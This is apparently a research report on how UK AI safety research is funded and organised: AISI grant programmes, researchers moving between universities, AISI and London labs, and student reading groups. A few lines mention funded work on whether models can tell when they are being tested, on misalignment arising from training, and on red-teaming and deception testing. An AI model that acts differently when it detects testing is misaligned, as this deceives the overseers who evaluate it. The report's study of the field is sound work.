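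UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The recipients are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

UKRI organised the reviewing for the systemic grants as it does for other sciences, and people outside AISI made the first selection. For the Alignment Project, AISI made the first selection itself, and the timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the results of that selection. AISI staff then worked with the shortlisted teams on their research plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. About six in ten shortlisted teams won a grant, compared with one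 in four in the systemic programme.

A coalition of 16 backers funds the grants. AISI, UKRI and ARIA are British public bodies. Two backers are Canadian, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR, and one is the Australian government's AI safety institute. The corporate backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The other six are philanthropic funds and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

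The fund started with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported at the launch that AWS was contributing £5 million in cloud computing credits. The average grant is about £370,000 in cash if the £27 million includes those credits, and about £450,000 if it doesn't.

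Sharing a backer is only a weak connection when the backer doesn't choose the projects, and AISI says its own staff, the reviewers and the board chose them. The advisers who guide the project's research direction are a better indication of whose ideas shape it. UK AISI names seven advisers. Six work at North American institutions, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, and the seventh, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. None is listed from a British university, though a UK government institute runs the fund.

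### Where the alignment money went

When announcing the awards, neither AISI nor the government said how many had gone to British universities. AISI described three of the 60 projects. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system designed to judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

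Recipients have announced other grants. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a grant for five researchers to work full time for two years on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Stanford's management science department reported two more Stanford projects in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system, and the other will study what data an AI agent needs to learn people's honest preferences.

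That makes ten projects, assuming AISI counts the four Canadian ones among its 60. Five are Canadian, four American and one German. The sample is badly skewed because AISI had reason to pick famous names for its announcement, and the rest are included because their own institutions publicised them. It can't show what share of the other 50 went to Britain.

The grants show how small the field can be at the top. Bengio founded one of the winning organisations and advises the project on its research direction. Mila, where he also holds a post, is a partner in one of Oxford's systemic safety grants. None of this suggests impropriety, but a British researcher who joins the programme joins a network in which some of the central people are in Montreal and California.

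The number of British winners on AISI's full list of awardees could be compared with Britain's share of AI safety articles, as counted by the Emerging Technology Observatory. If the 60 awards matched that share, two to four would be British. Ten or more would be far above it, which could mean that British alignment research is unusually strong, or only that British researchers were more likely to hear about a British fund and apply. The number of applicants from each country would help show which explanation is right.

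The two award lists could also be compared. The systemic grants name 48 project leaders. If several of them also won money from the Alignment Project, AISI would have begun to build a lasting group of grant holders at British universities. If none did, the case for several communities that share a name would be stronger. No overlap is easier to imagine, because it isn't obvious why someone who studies AI in the courts would turn to training dynamics. But the teams at Edinburgh, King's and Leeds that study cooperation among agents could plausibly apply to both programmes.

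### The Challenge Fund, ARIA and private donors

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, between its two other programmes. It offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits worldwide, according to AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The fund covered questions such as how to protect AI systems against manipulation and misuse.

The terms in UK AISI's *Grants* tie researchers to the funder. Each shortlisted team works with a "research sponsor" from AISI, typically for two weeks, to improve its proposal. Teams that win a grant report on their milestones, attend regular progress meetings with AISI, and are paid monthly in arrears. A winner at Leeds would speak to AISI every few weeks but might never meet a winner at Southampton. Payment in arrears also favours universities, which can cover salaries until the money arrives, over new and small organisations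 that can't.

ARIA backs the Alignment Project and also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. Any full count of public money for British safety research should include that programme's awards, because ARIA chooses the recipients separately from AISI and could be supporting quite different people.

The largest private donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It spent about $12 million (£9 million at the time) worldwide on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. This was only a small part of its giving on AI. The Alignment Project's £27 million is three times as much. For a British university that wants to do alignment research, AISI has become at least as important a source of money as Coefficient Giving, the American foundation that did most to build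 the field.

Some researchers receive both kinds of funding. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on teaching a model good behaviour partway through its training, had grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. A British researcher with both grants would have ties to a London institute and an American foundation, but neither grant would require a tie to another British university.

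### Whether a shared funder makes a community

The 13 universities in the systemic projects are connected almost entirely through AISI, which has a tie to each of them. Without AISI, the network would split into three pairs that applied together and seven universities on their own. A community would hold together much better than that if its funder closed.

The programme may have created links among grant holders that did not exist when they applied. Research Connect reported that the systemic grants would come with meetings, workshops and chances to meet AISI and the other grant holders. One good workshop could be enough for the three teams that study cooperation among agents to start a joint paper, and with only twenty projects, everyone could get to know everyone else in a year. The award list could not show any such links because it dates from before the work began.

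Later papers could show whether the grants created links between researchers. Of the 82 shortlisted applications, 20 won grants and 62 did not. All 82 had passed the same reviewers, so the two groups should be roughly similar in quality. If members of the winning teams went on to write more papers with each other than members of the losing teams did, the grants probably created those links. If both groups did so equally often, the grants probably made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because AISI's final choice was not random, and its preference for variety could have made the winners less likely to collaborate. It would still be far better evidence than a shared funder.

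The Alignment Project works differently because it has no British core. A British winner gets a grant from AISI, advice from AISI's researchers and perhaps computing resources from an American company, and the other winners we know of are at places such as Stanford, Toronto and Tübingen. All of this helps the researcher and, in terms of the four possible answers, strengthens ties to London and abroad, but it does nothing in particular for a separate community of British universities.

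Canada has joined a global fund while keeping a national programme. Its four alignment projects get their money through the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Each receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Brooks reports that they bring that programme to 16 projects, all overseen by two directors. A grant holder in Alberta therefore belongs to both the international fund and a Canadian group. The systemic grants could have become the British equivalent, and AISI had said that larger awards would follow. By mid-2025, though, its grants page listed the scheme as closed to applications and mentioned no larger round, and the next two programmes were open to applicants worldwide. UKRI still funds national programmes, such as Responsible AI UK, but they are not about alignment.

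### How long the money lasts

The government and AISI both promised in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and AISI still expected this in March, according to its website. By August, the website stated that AISI was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason there, but the first round may have used up the money. In February the government said the fund would make £27 million available, and by August AISI said it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round. A second round may therefore have needed new backers or a new budget. The extra money the government promised AISI in October could pay for more grants, but it could equally go on staff and testing.

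An uncertain second round of grants is a serious problem for a university department. A British PhD takes three to four years. The systemic grants lasted 12 months, the Canadian alignment awards last one or two years, and the Tübingen grant lasts two, so none of these would fund a whole PhD. They suit postdoctoral researchers, whom a department can hire for a year or two and who need another job when the grant ends. A lecturer at Leeds or Coventry who won £200,000 in 2025 could build a small team, but without a further grant would probably have lost it by the end of 2026.

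## Where researchers move between universities, the AI Security Institute and London labs

When a one-year grant ends, the researchers it funded need new jobs, and AISI and the frontier labs in London have been hiring. These moves can strengthen or weaken the academic community, depending on whether people return to universities.

### Whom AISI hires

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". An AISI page with older wording lists the same three organisations but gives a figure of only "over 30", so the technical staff roughly tripled between the two. Both descriptions are recruitment copy, and AISI also employs people from UCL and Edinburgh.

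AISI's leaders in June 2026 had similar backgrounds. According to its *About* page, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Christopher Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Chief technology officer Jade Leung had run a team at OpenAI, and interim director Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Oxford was the only British university named on the page.

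Several of these people have since changed jobs, and a university whose link to AISI depends on one senior person can lose it quickly. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that AISI appointed Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on technology, as director in August. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September to become vice-chair, and is taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's *Careers* now describes Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, as a former research director.

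Academics can also work with AISI without leaving their universities. The AISI page that named Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford as example partners invited researchers anywhere to send a CV, a 500-word proposal and a list of publications. Projects usually lasted four to six months and ended in a joint paper, shared code or a public dataset. AISI decided case by case whether to provide funding or computing. At least one of these collaborations led to a longer tie, as Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon later became an adviser to the Alignment Project. AISI also ran workshops to "strengthen the AI safety community", and held the first series at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

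More recent documents mention companies more often than universities. In September 2026, AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, mentioned possible joint work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan, and named no university.

### Fourteen careers

The table below covers fourteen researchers. The first nine have studied or held a post at a university outside Oxford and Cambridge. The other five are included for comparison.

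| Person | University | Moved to | Year | University post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kirk | UCL | AISI | Finished PhD 2025 | None listed |
| Alexandra Souly | UCL | AISI | Undated | None listed |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Edinburgh | New York University, then AISI | Undated | None listed at present |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Edinburgh | Carnegie Mellon, with a part-time post at Google DeepMind | Left 2024 | Assistant professor in the US |
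| Verena Rieser | Heriot-Watt | Google DeepMind | 2023 | Honorary professor at Heriot-Watt |
| Edward Hughes | Queen Mary | Google DeepMind | Undated | Has a profile at LSE |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial | Google DeepMind | 2017 | Kept his chair part-time |
| Tim Rocktäschel | UCL | Google DeepMind, then his own company | At the company by 2026 | Professor at UCL |
| Edward Grefenstette | Oxford | Several companies, now Google DeepMind | Undated | Honorary professor at UCL |
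| Christopher Summerfield | Oxford | AISI | 2024 | Professor when appointed |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | AISI | Left the directorship by 2026 | Supervises at Oxford |
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge | AISI | 2024 | On secondment |
| Xander Davies | Oxford | AISI | Undated | PhD student while at AISI |
| Henry Shevlin | Cambridge | Google DeepMind | 2026 | Associate director of a centre when hired |

The fourteen researchers in the table are not a random sample. Seven have worked at AISI, so the table covers at most 7 per cent of its technical staff of more than 100. Four of those seven have public profiles on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme that favours people who work on alignment and on attacking models. An assurance specialist who joined from York and does not mentor would be harder to find. The search also started from AISI and the London labs, so it would have missed a lecturer who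 moved from York to Bristol.

### Leaving for good

Kirk finished a PhD at UCL in January 2025 and is now the acting lead of an AISI team that tests whether models are aligned, according to MATS. Souly studied machine learning in the same UCL laboratory, the DARK Lab, after a mathematics degree at Cambridge, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. She also went to AISI, to test models for weaknesses. Two people are too few to establish a regular route from the lab to AISI, but they show that its graduates can move there.

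A university loses a future supervisor when someone like Kirk leaves. Stickland has mentored on three safety fellowships, according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, so he is training new researchers, but in programmes that no British university runs. Researchers can keep publishing with former colleagues for a while after they move. ML Anthology's *Grefenstette, Edward* lists a 2025 conference paper by Kirk and both his former supervisors, though they may have started it before he left.

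Three researchers who studied or worked at Edinburgh went on to American universities. Stickland took his PhD at Edinburgh and did postdoctoral work at New York University before joining AISI. Kasirzadeh was a fellow and research lead at Edinburgh from January 2022 to June 2024, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon with a part-time post at Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. Gyevnár, her co-author on the studies of safety and ethics papers, also went from Edinburgh to Carnegie Mellon, so two people who could have started an Edinburgh group now work together in Pittsburgh.

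Some of these moves are weak evidence about safety research. Hughes's PhD at Queen Mary was in string theory, according to LSE, and he later worked on cooperation between AI systems at Google DeepMind, so his career is not a sign of a safety group at Queen Mary.

### Holding two posts

Shanahan became a full professor at Imperial in 2006 and joined DeepMind in 2017, according to Imperial College London. He kept his chair part-time, according to Edge. Rocktäschel, who runs the DARK Lab at UCL, was a director at Google DeepMind and earlier a manager at Meta, according to London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel*. Grefenstette began at Oxford and is a research director at Google DeepMind and an honorary professor at UCL, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Edward Grefenstette*.

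Honorary professors are usually unpaid, and their involvement with a university varies widely. Rieser left a full professorship at Heriot-Watt, in Edinburgh, for Google DeepMind in 2023. In July 2025 she returned to give a talk about aligning AI with people who disagree about what is safe, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Whose Gold?* (2025). A talk maintains a connection, but a much weaker one than running a research group.

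Students gain most from a supervisor with a second post. Kirk wrote on his student web page that Rocktäschel and Grefenstette jointly supervised him, so he had two supervisors with experience of industrial research. But a professor with a full-time job at a company has less time for students. Access to models is a less certain benefit, because a company has little reason to let a supervisor's students use unreleased systems, and if it did, it would probably want a say in what they published.

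Dual posts also make co-authorship maps harder to read. Suppose a professor with posts at both UCL and Google DeepMind writes a paper with three UCL students, which creates six links between pairs of co-authors. All six are inside the university if the analyst places the professor at UCL, but three become links between UCL and a London lab if the analyst chooses Google DeepMind, even though all four people may work in the same place. A few such people could make UCL look closely tied to Google DeepMind on a map.

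These arrangements also exist outside safety research, and UCL and Google DeepMind would have close ties even without it. Marc Deisenroth works on weather, nuclear fusion and robotics. He holds UCL's Google DeepMind Chair and is also a research director at the company, according to his web page, *Marc Deisenroth*.

A second post can also lead away from safety research. Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a London company that aims to build an AI system that improves itself without human involvement. In April 2026 it had about 20 people and had reportedly raised $500 million, according to Pratty's *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (2026). By September, TNW's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* put the sum at $650 million. Many safety researchers regard self-improving AI as one of the main dangers. Rocktäschel also heads the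 DARK Lab, which has trained people who now test models for the government and may one day have to test his company's system.

The closest link between a university and AISI is at Oxford. Davies leads AISI's red-teaming group while studying for an Oxford PhD under Gal, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*, and Gal has been AISI's research director. Their joint work can therefore contribute to both Davies's thesis and the government's testing. None of the nine researchers from other universities has a similar arrangement.

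Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge also ran the systemic safety grants, which mostly went to other universities. According to CSER, the existential risk centre at Cambridge, Avin came to AISI on secondment to lead the programme with Summerfield. Summerfield was a professor at Oxford when AISI appointed him (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Outside reviewers and a panel narrowed the applications, so the two men could not simply have favoured people they knew, but they could shape what the programme counted as a safety problem.

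### Coming back

Six people in the table left a university outside Oxford and Cambridge for a job elsewhere: Kirk, Souly, Stickland, Kasirzadeh, Rieser and Hughes. None has returned to a full-time post at a British university. This would be weak evidence even if the six were a random sample. If a quarter of all leavers eventually came back, six chosen at random would include no returners nearly one time in five. If half came back, the chance would be under 2 per cent. The table therefore counts against most leavers returning, but a substantial minority could do so.

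It may also be too early to tell. AISI opened in late 2023, and in 2024 it advertised a post of 12 to 24 months on loan or secondment. Someone who took it would have been due back in 2025 or 2026. By December 2025 AISI was advertising a permanent job, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, at £115,000. Two adverts don't establish a policy, and AISI still takes people on secondment, but a permanent contract gives a researcher less reason to go back.

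In 2025 the government also ran a fellowship that lent technical staff to the science department, which housed AISI at the time. Fellows needed a contract with a British organisation that outlasted the fellowship, according to *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025), a notice from C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre. The fellowship was for work on open-source AI, but similar terms would suit a lecturer at Bristol who wanted to spend a year at AISI and then return.

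The universities also recruit from elsewhere. Vasilios Mavroudis, who studies how to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, especially in cyber security, is a senior fellow at King's (King's College London, *Vasilios Mavroudis*). People who leave AISI's leadership can also choose universities abroad, as Leung's fellowship shows.

Two of the nine moved between universities outside Oxford and Cambridge earlier in their careers. Shanahan went from Imperial to Queen Mary and back in the 1990s, and Rieser did postdoctoral work at Edinburgh before her professorship at Heriot-Watt. Each stayed within one city, and neither moved because of a British safety community, which did not yet exist.

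### Pay, computers and unreleased models

AISI pays most new technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its red-team advert. In 2026, the Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term post in its defence and national security team. The bottom of AISI's range is 27 per cent above the top of the Turing's. The Turing Institute is not a university, and the two jobs may need different experience, so the gap for a lecturer could be larger or smaller.

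The difference comes from a "technical talent allowance". At the lowest of the five levels in the advert, basic civil service pay is £39,850, less than the Turing post, and the allowance adds at least £25,150. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, almost half the salary. The government added the allowance because it could not hire these people on its normal pay scale. Most British universities also pay on a common scale, so a department that wanted to compete would need to find a similar supplement.

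Grants do little to close the pay gap. A researcher in the middle of AISI's salary range costs at least £123,000 a year with pension contributions. A systemic safety grant of £200,000 would employ that person for about a year and a half, with nothing left for students or equipment.

Computing is another reason for researchers to move to AISI, which has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the AI Research Resource, the national set of computers for AI research. Universities use these machines too, so researchers who move to AISI get priority on computers they may already use. AISI also has a budget of £66 million a year, more than sixteen times the total of all twenty systemic safety grants.

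Grants can help with computing more than with pay. UK AISI offered Alignment Project teams cloud computing and commercial model credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". This support could keep some researchers in universities. But the credits only cover models already on sale, while AISI's own staff can study several frontier models before release. Researchers who want to study a new model before its release have to work at AISI, at the company that built it, or with one of the few outside groups that companies give early access.

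Pay and computing are incentives, but the evidence that they cause people to leave is indirect. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving attributes his departure from DeepMind to public service and coordination, which he calls "important and under-resourced", and not to pay. He was writing on AISI's website to persuade others to follow him, so he was unlikely to dwell on money. He also came from a company, and a postdoc on a short university contract might have different priorities.

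Secondments offer a way to separate pay from other motives. The 2025 fellowship reimbursed a person's actual salary up to £85,000, so a lecturer who took it would probably have earned no more than before. Anyone who accepts those terms presumably wants the work, access to models or the contacts. Pay would look like a minor cause of moves if university staff readily accepted secondments but seldom took permanent jobs at AISI, and a major one if they turned down secondments but took the permanent jobs.

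### Whether the movement binds the universities together

Researchers who spend time working in London could connect universities that have little direct contact. For example, a UCL graduate and an Edinburgh graduate could spend two years on the same AISI team, then take posts in Leeds and Bristol and keep working together. Physicists from different universities form similar ties at large shared laboratories.

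Kirk, Souly, Stickland and Davies have all worked on AISI's red teams, so graduates of UCL, Edinburgh and Oxford have probably got to know one another there. So far, however, they are connected as employees of a government body in London. UCL and Edinburgh benefit only if the former students write papers with their old departments or return to academic posts.

Alternatively, the universities may mainly supply people to a community based elsewhere. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) presents this as a national strength, arguing that Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and other universities produce a steady stream of AI graduates and that researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree. By that measure, a graduate who stays in Britain to work at AISI is a success even if they never work at a university again.

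Researchers can come through a movement as well as a job market. As a student, Kirk described himself as "an aspiring effective altruist and rationalist", which is close to the outlook that Ahmed and colleagues traced through the whole field. AISI does not depend on universities for all its recruits. According to its *Control Red Team*, it accepts a safety fellowship as experience for some posts and does not require a degree or a conference paper.

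A department can lose graduates without becoming weaker. A lab whose students get jobs at AISI may attract better applicants, and its professors gain contacts with early access to models. Many academic fields send most of their PhDs into industry and remain communities because enough people stay to train the next group. A department with one or two safety lecturers cannot count on that.

In alignment and testing advanced models, researchers' careers fit the supply reading better. UCL and Imperial look like parts of a London network, since their professors work at Google DeepMind and UCL's graduates go to AISI. Edinburgh looks more like a branch of an international field, since its researchers move to New York and Pittsburgh. Excluding the London universities leaves only Stickland, Kasirzadeh and Rieser from the first nine, and none of them has moved between British cities except to go to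 London.

The table includes nobody from York, Bristol or Southampton, and assurance researchers may move along different routes, such as to regulators and engineering companies. AISI could also make movement easier by letting researchers join without relocating. Its staff can work from government offices in Bristol and Edinburgh, among other cities, and the permanent post it advertised in December 2025 could be part-time. A researcher could in principle work half the week for AISI in Bristol and half at the university, and a few people doing that would connect the two institutions more closely than any of the careers in the table.

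## Student groups and the London programmes they lead to

A PhD is the usual way into AI safety research, but a student can also join a campus reading group, take a technical course, spend three months on a research programme in London and then apply to AISI. Universities from Edinburgh to Cardiff have groups that start people on this route. Regular contact between these groups would be an early sign that younger researchers were forming a national community.

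### How the groups began

In mid-2022 about 16 student groups worldwide ran substantial activities on AI safety, five of them British. One was at Oxford, one was at Cambridge, and the other three were the effective altruism societies at Imperial, LSE and Warwick, where AI safety was one cause among several. By November there were about 30 groups worldwide.

Imperial's society ran a weekly reading group on AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and PhD students in computing. It gave away more than 100 books and invited speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. Eleven members went on a retreat to work on a prize problem about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Francis Rhys Ward, the PhD student who directed the group, also lectured on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI ethics module.

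Some organisers already advised running these activities under an AI safety name, because few computing students would guess that effective altruism had anything to do with their subject. A group that does not mention effective altruism today may still have grown out of such a society. Bristol looks like an example, since one web address for BAISC's *University of Bristol’s Student-Run AI Safety Group*, the group's home page, carries the name EA Bristol. Warwick has kept the older arrangement. AI safety is still one of the reading groups in the effective altruism society there, according to EA Warwick's *How can we tackle the world’s most pressing problems?*

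### The groups outside London

Edinburgh has the longest public record. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh's *About Us* advertises a weekly discussion group, an introductory course and talks, and lists 19 past talks with dates. Thirteen took place in 2023, but only one took place between December 2023 and September 2025, when the talks resumed. The list may be incomplete, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

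Most of the Edinburgh group's speakers came from North American universities and research groups, Google DeepMind, or Oxford and Cambridge, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. No speaker seems to have come from a British university other than Edinburgh, Oxford or Cambridge, apart from Verena Rieser, who had recently left Heriot-Watt for Google DeepMind. The 2025 talks were more local, and at least two of the four speakers, Aryo Gema and Neel Rajani, were Edinburgh PhD students.

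Durham's group has moved closer to research. In 2024 its members met weekly for courses on alignment and AI governance, according to Durham SU's *AI Safety Durham*. The group now calls itself the AI Safety Initiative. Its team includes two PhD researchers, one in law and one in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and members have published at leading AI and law conferences, according to Durham AISI's *About Us*. As Durham AISI's *Get Involved* shows, the group also encourages students to write to their MPs, a political activity that a departmental seminar would lack.

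Bristol has three reading groups, one general, one technical and one on policy. Nottingham runs two introductory courses, which it calls fellowships, one technical and one on governance, according to NAISI's *Nottingham’s Student-Run AI Safety Group*. The Bristol and Nottingham websites have the same section headings in the same order and credit the courses they borrow from in almost identical words, so either one group copied the other or both started from the same template. This is the clearest sign of a link between two groups outside London, but it is weak evidence, because an organiser can copy a web page without contacting anybody.

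AI Safety Cardiff University offers free membership, talks, socials and an introductory course to students of any subject. Three students at St Andrews founded a hub with a seven- or eight-week programme, according to Ramillon's *AI Safety Hub Launched in St Andrews*. The article dates from early 2024 at the latest, since it describes the European Union as still drafting its AI law. It is unclear whether the hub continued after its founders left.

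Glasgow has had at least one public meeting on the subject, which 23 people attended at the university union, according to Axiom's *AI Risk*. Neither Glasgow nor Manchester, one of the country's largest universities, appears to have a standing group. Small societies often organise through WhatsApp or Instagram, so either could have one that outsiders would not easily find.

| University | First known activity | Latest known activity | Organisers named |
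|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Not known | Undated | 1 |
| Cardiff | Not known | Undated | Not public |
| Durham | 2024 | 2025 or later | 4 students, 2 PhD researchers |
| Edinburgh | October 2022 | October 2025 | None |
| Nottingham | Not known | Spring 2026 | 2 |
| St Andrews | Early 2024 or before | The launch | 3 founders |
| Warwick | 2022 | Undated | None |

None of these groups publishes its membership or names a funder. They may need very little money, since a reading group needs only snacks and a free room. In 2022 organisers could claim the cost of food and books from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and by 2025 they could also seek funding from Kairos, which specifically supports AI safety groups. If the British groups took money from either, they would share a funder with similar groups in America.

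### The London groups

Arcadia Impact, a non-profit that began as the London EA Hub, supports the effective altruism societies at Imperial, UCL, King's and LSE. It mentors student organisers, runs retreats and encourages the four societies to work together. Together with the societies, it has also held a social for students from all four universities. No other group of British universities outside Oxford and Cambridge seems to have similar support.

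In its first year or so, more than 200 students applied to the societies' reading groups, fewer than two in every thousand of the about 114,000 students at the four universities. Some of the groups were about causes other than AI. Arcadia said that London's student groups had long had fewer reliable organisers than those at comparable universities.

Arcadia also ran Safe AI London, which helped people in the city find careers in reducing the risks of advanced AI. Arcadia's website now lists five projects, which do not include Safe AI London. It supports students through a project called Impact First, which covers several causes and also runs a shared office for people working on them. Manifund's *LEAH Coworking Space*, an earlier description of that office, lists 25 desks and gives its purpose as work related to effective altruism.

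Single events can draw far more people than a weekly group. A UCL debate in February 2024 on whether AI threatens human existence attracted 130 people (He and Harrison, *AI Safety Debate*). King's also has a reading group, active in June 2025, that discusses safety alongside other machine learning topics, such as reinforcement learning (King's AI Reading Group, *Kings AI Reading Group*). It invites members to present papers, so it resembles a research seminar more than the introductory courses at Cardiff or Nottingham.

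### Where the courses come from

BAISC bases its Bristol sessions on two external courses, one by ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research, and one by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses. Nottingham draws on both, and Edinburgh's introductory course follows BlueDot's alignment curriculum.

Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the first version of BlueDot's curriculum in January 2021, and reading groups at Cambridge used it that year. According to *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, his account for his old Cambridge college, Bernardi ran the courses and had meant to continue his own research alongside them, but demand grew so fast that he and his colleagues founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and relocated its headquarters to San Francisco in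 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Its first course, in 2022, had 400 participants. It trained 3,500 people in 2024 and has now trained more than 10,000.

A student who takes the course in Edinburgh uses material that an OpenAI researcher wrote, Cambridge students developed and a Californian organisation now maintains. No British university outside Oxford and Cambridge contributed to it.

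Students elsewhere learn in much the same way. In early 2022 the effective altruism society at Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, taught the same curriculum to 33 people. The University of Toronto's *Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI) St George* describes a group with fellowships, discussion groups, socials and workshops, and QuASI, at the University of Queensland, offers reading fellowships and structured discussions. The groups at Cardiff and Nottingham therefore look like local examples of a standard model. Some groups even share a name, as Georgia Tech and Durham both have an "AI Safety Initiative".

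A common curriculum is weak evidence of a national community. Chemistry students in Leeds and Chicago may learn from the same textbook, which makes them part of the same discipline but is no evidence that Leeds has close ties with Bristol. Kuhn's advice to look at how people are educated still applies, but here education connects each British group more closely to organisations in London and California than to other British groups.

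Field-builders disagree about whether campuses need their own courses. Some funders and experienced organisers have told would-be founders of local groups to send people to BlueDot, which has professional staff, can teach many more people and would spare each campus from duplicating the work. Those who favour local groups reply that BlueDot turns away many good applicants. In March 2025 it was accepting 28 per cent of applicants to its alignment course and 47 per cent to its governance course. They add that people learn to run organisations by running a small one, and that meeting in person keeps members motivated. BlueDot came out of a local group, and its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, agreed with much of the case for starting more of them.

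The argument about meeting in person matters most for Britain. An online course can teach the material equally well in Durham or Delhi, but it doesn't introduce a law student in Durham to a nearby PhD researcher in interpretability. If the groups are creating academic ties, they are probably doing so within each university.

### From a reading group to a job

A hypothetical student at Nottingham might hear about AI safety online and join the introductory course in her second year. In the format BlueDot's predecessor used in 2022, four to six students and a facilitator met for an hour and a half each week after two and a half hours of reading, for a total of 32 hours over eight weeks. Students needed no background in machine learning.

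Reading groups persuade some people to work in AI safety. After the 2022 course at Georgia Tech, about 15 of the 33 participants said they planned to work in the field. Some may not follow through, and some may have applied because they were already leaning that way, so the course deserves only part of the credit.

Our student next needs to learn to run experiments. She can work through ARENA's materials with the technical group, apply for ARENA's own course in London, or look for a machine learning project in her department. Cambridge has workshops too, but the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) expects almost all applicants to its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* to live in Cambridge or London. It may pay the train fare for people coming from London. Someone in Nottingham could still apply.

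After graduating, a student can apply to LASR Labs, a research programme in London. According to LASR Labs, applications for summer 2026 closed on 30 March, and the organisers planned to make offers in May after a skills test and an interview. The full-time programme lasts 13 weeks. In the first week, participants assess possible projects and state their preferences. They then spend 12 weeks writing a paper in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor.

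LASR Labs pays each participant £11,000 and covers food and travel, so a student could afford to take part without family support. The pay is equivalent to £44,000 a year, slightly below the starting salary for the Alan Turing Institute's defence and security post. The 2026 summer programme ended on 16 October, after most British universities had started their autumn term, so it suits graduates better than undergraduates who need to return to their degrees.

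LASR Labs says that 90 per cent of its past participants work in AI safety or security, including at AISI, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The programme looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so many of them would have found such a job anyway. Participants' papers are better evidence of what the programme achieves, and half of those from the spring 2025 group were accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

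Some of these people go on to PhDs. LASR Labs has recruited supervisors from "top UK universities" as well as from Google DeepMind and AISI. Robert Kirk, who went from a UCL PhD to AISI, was a supervisor in the winter 2026 round. A Nottingham graduate on his team would meet him in an office in Shoreditch without either university having arranged it.

The alternatives are similar. MATS has held part of its programme in London. Pivotal, which grew out of a Swiss project on existential risk, offers nine weeks of mentored research there and pays fellows £6,000 to £8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation. It was recruiting its seventh group of fellows when it published *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London*, and its alumni have joined AISI and Google DeepMind.

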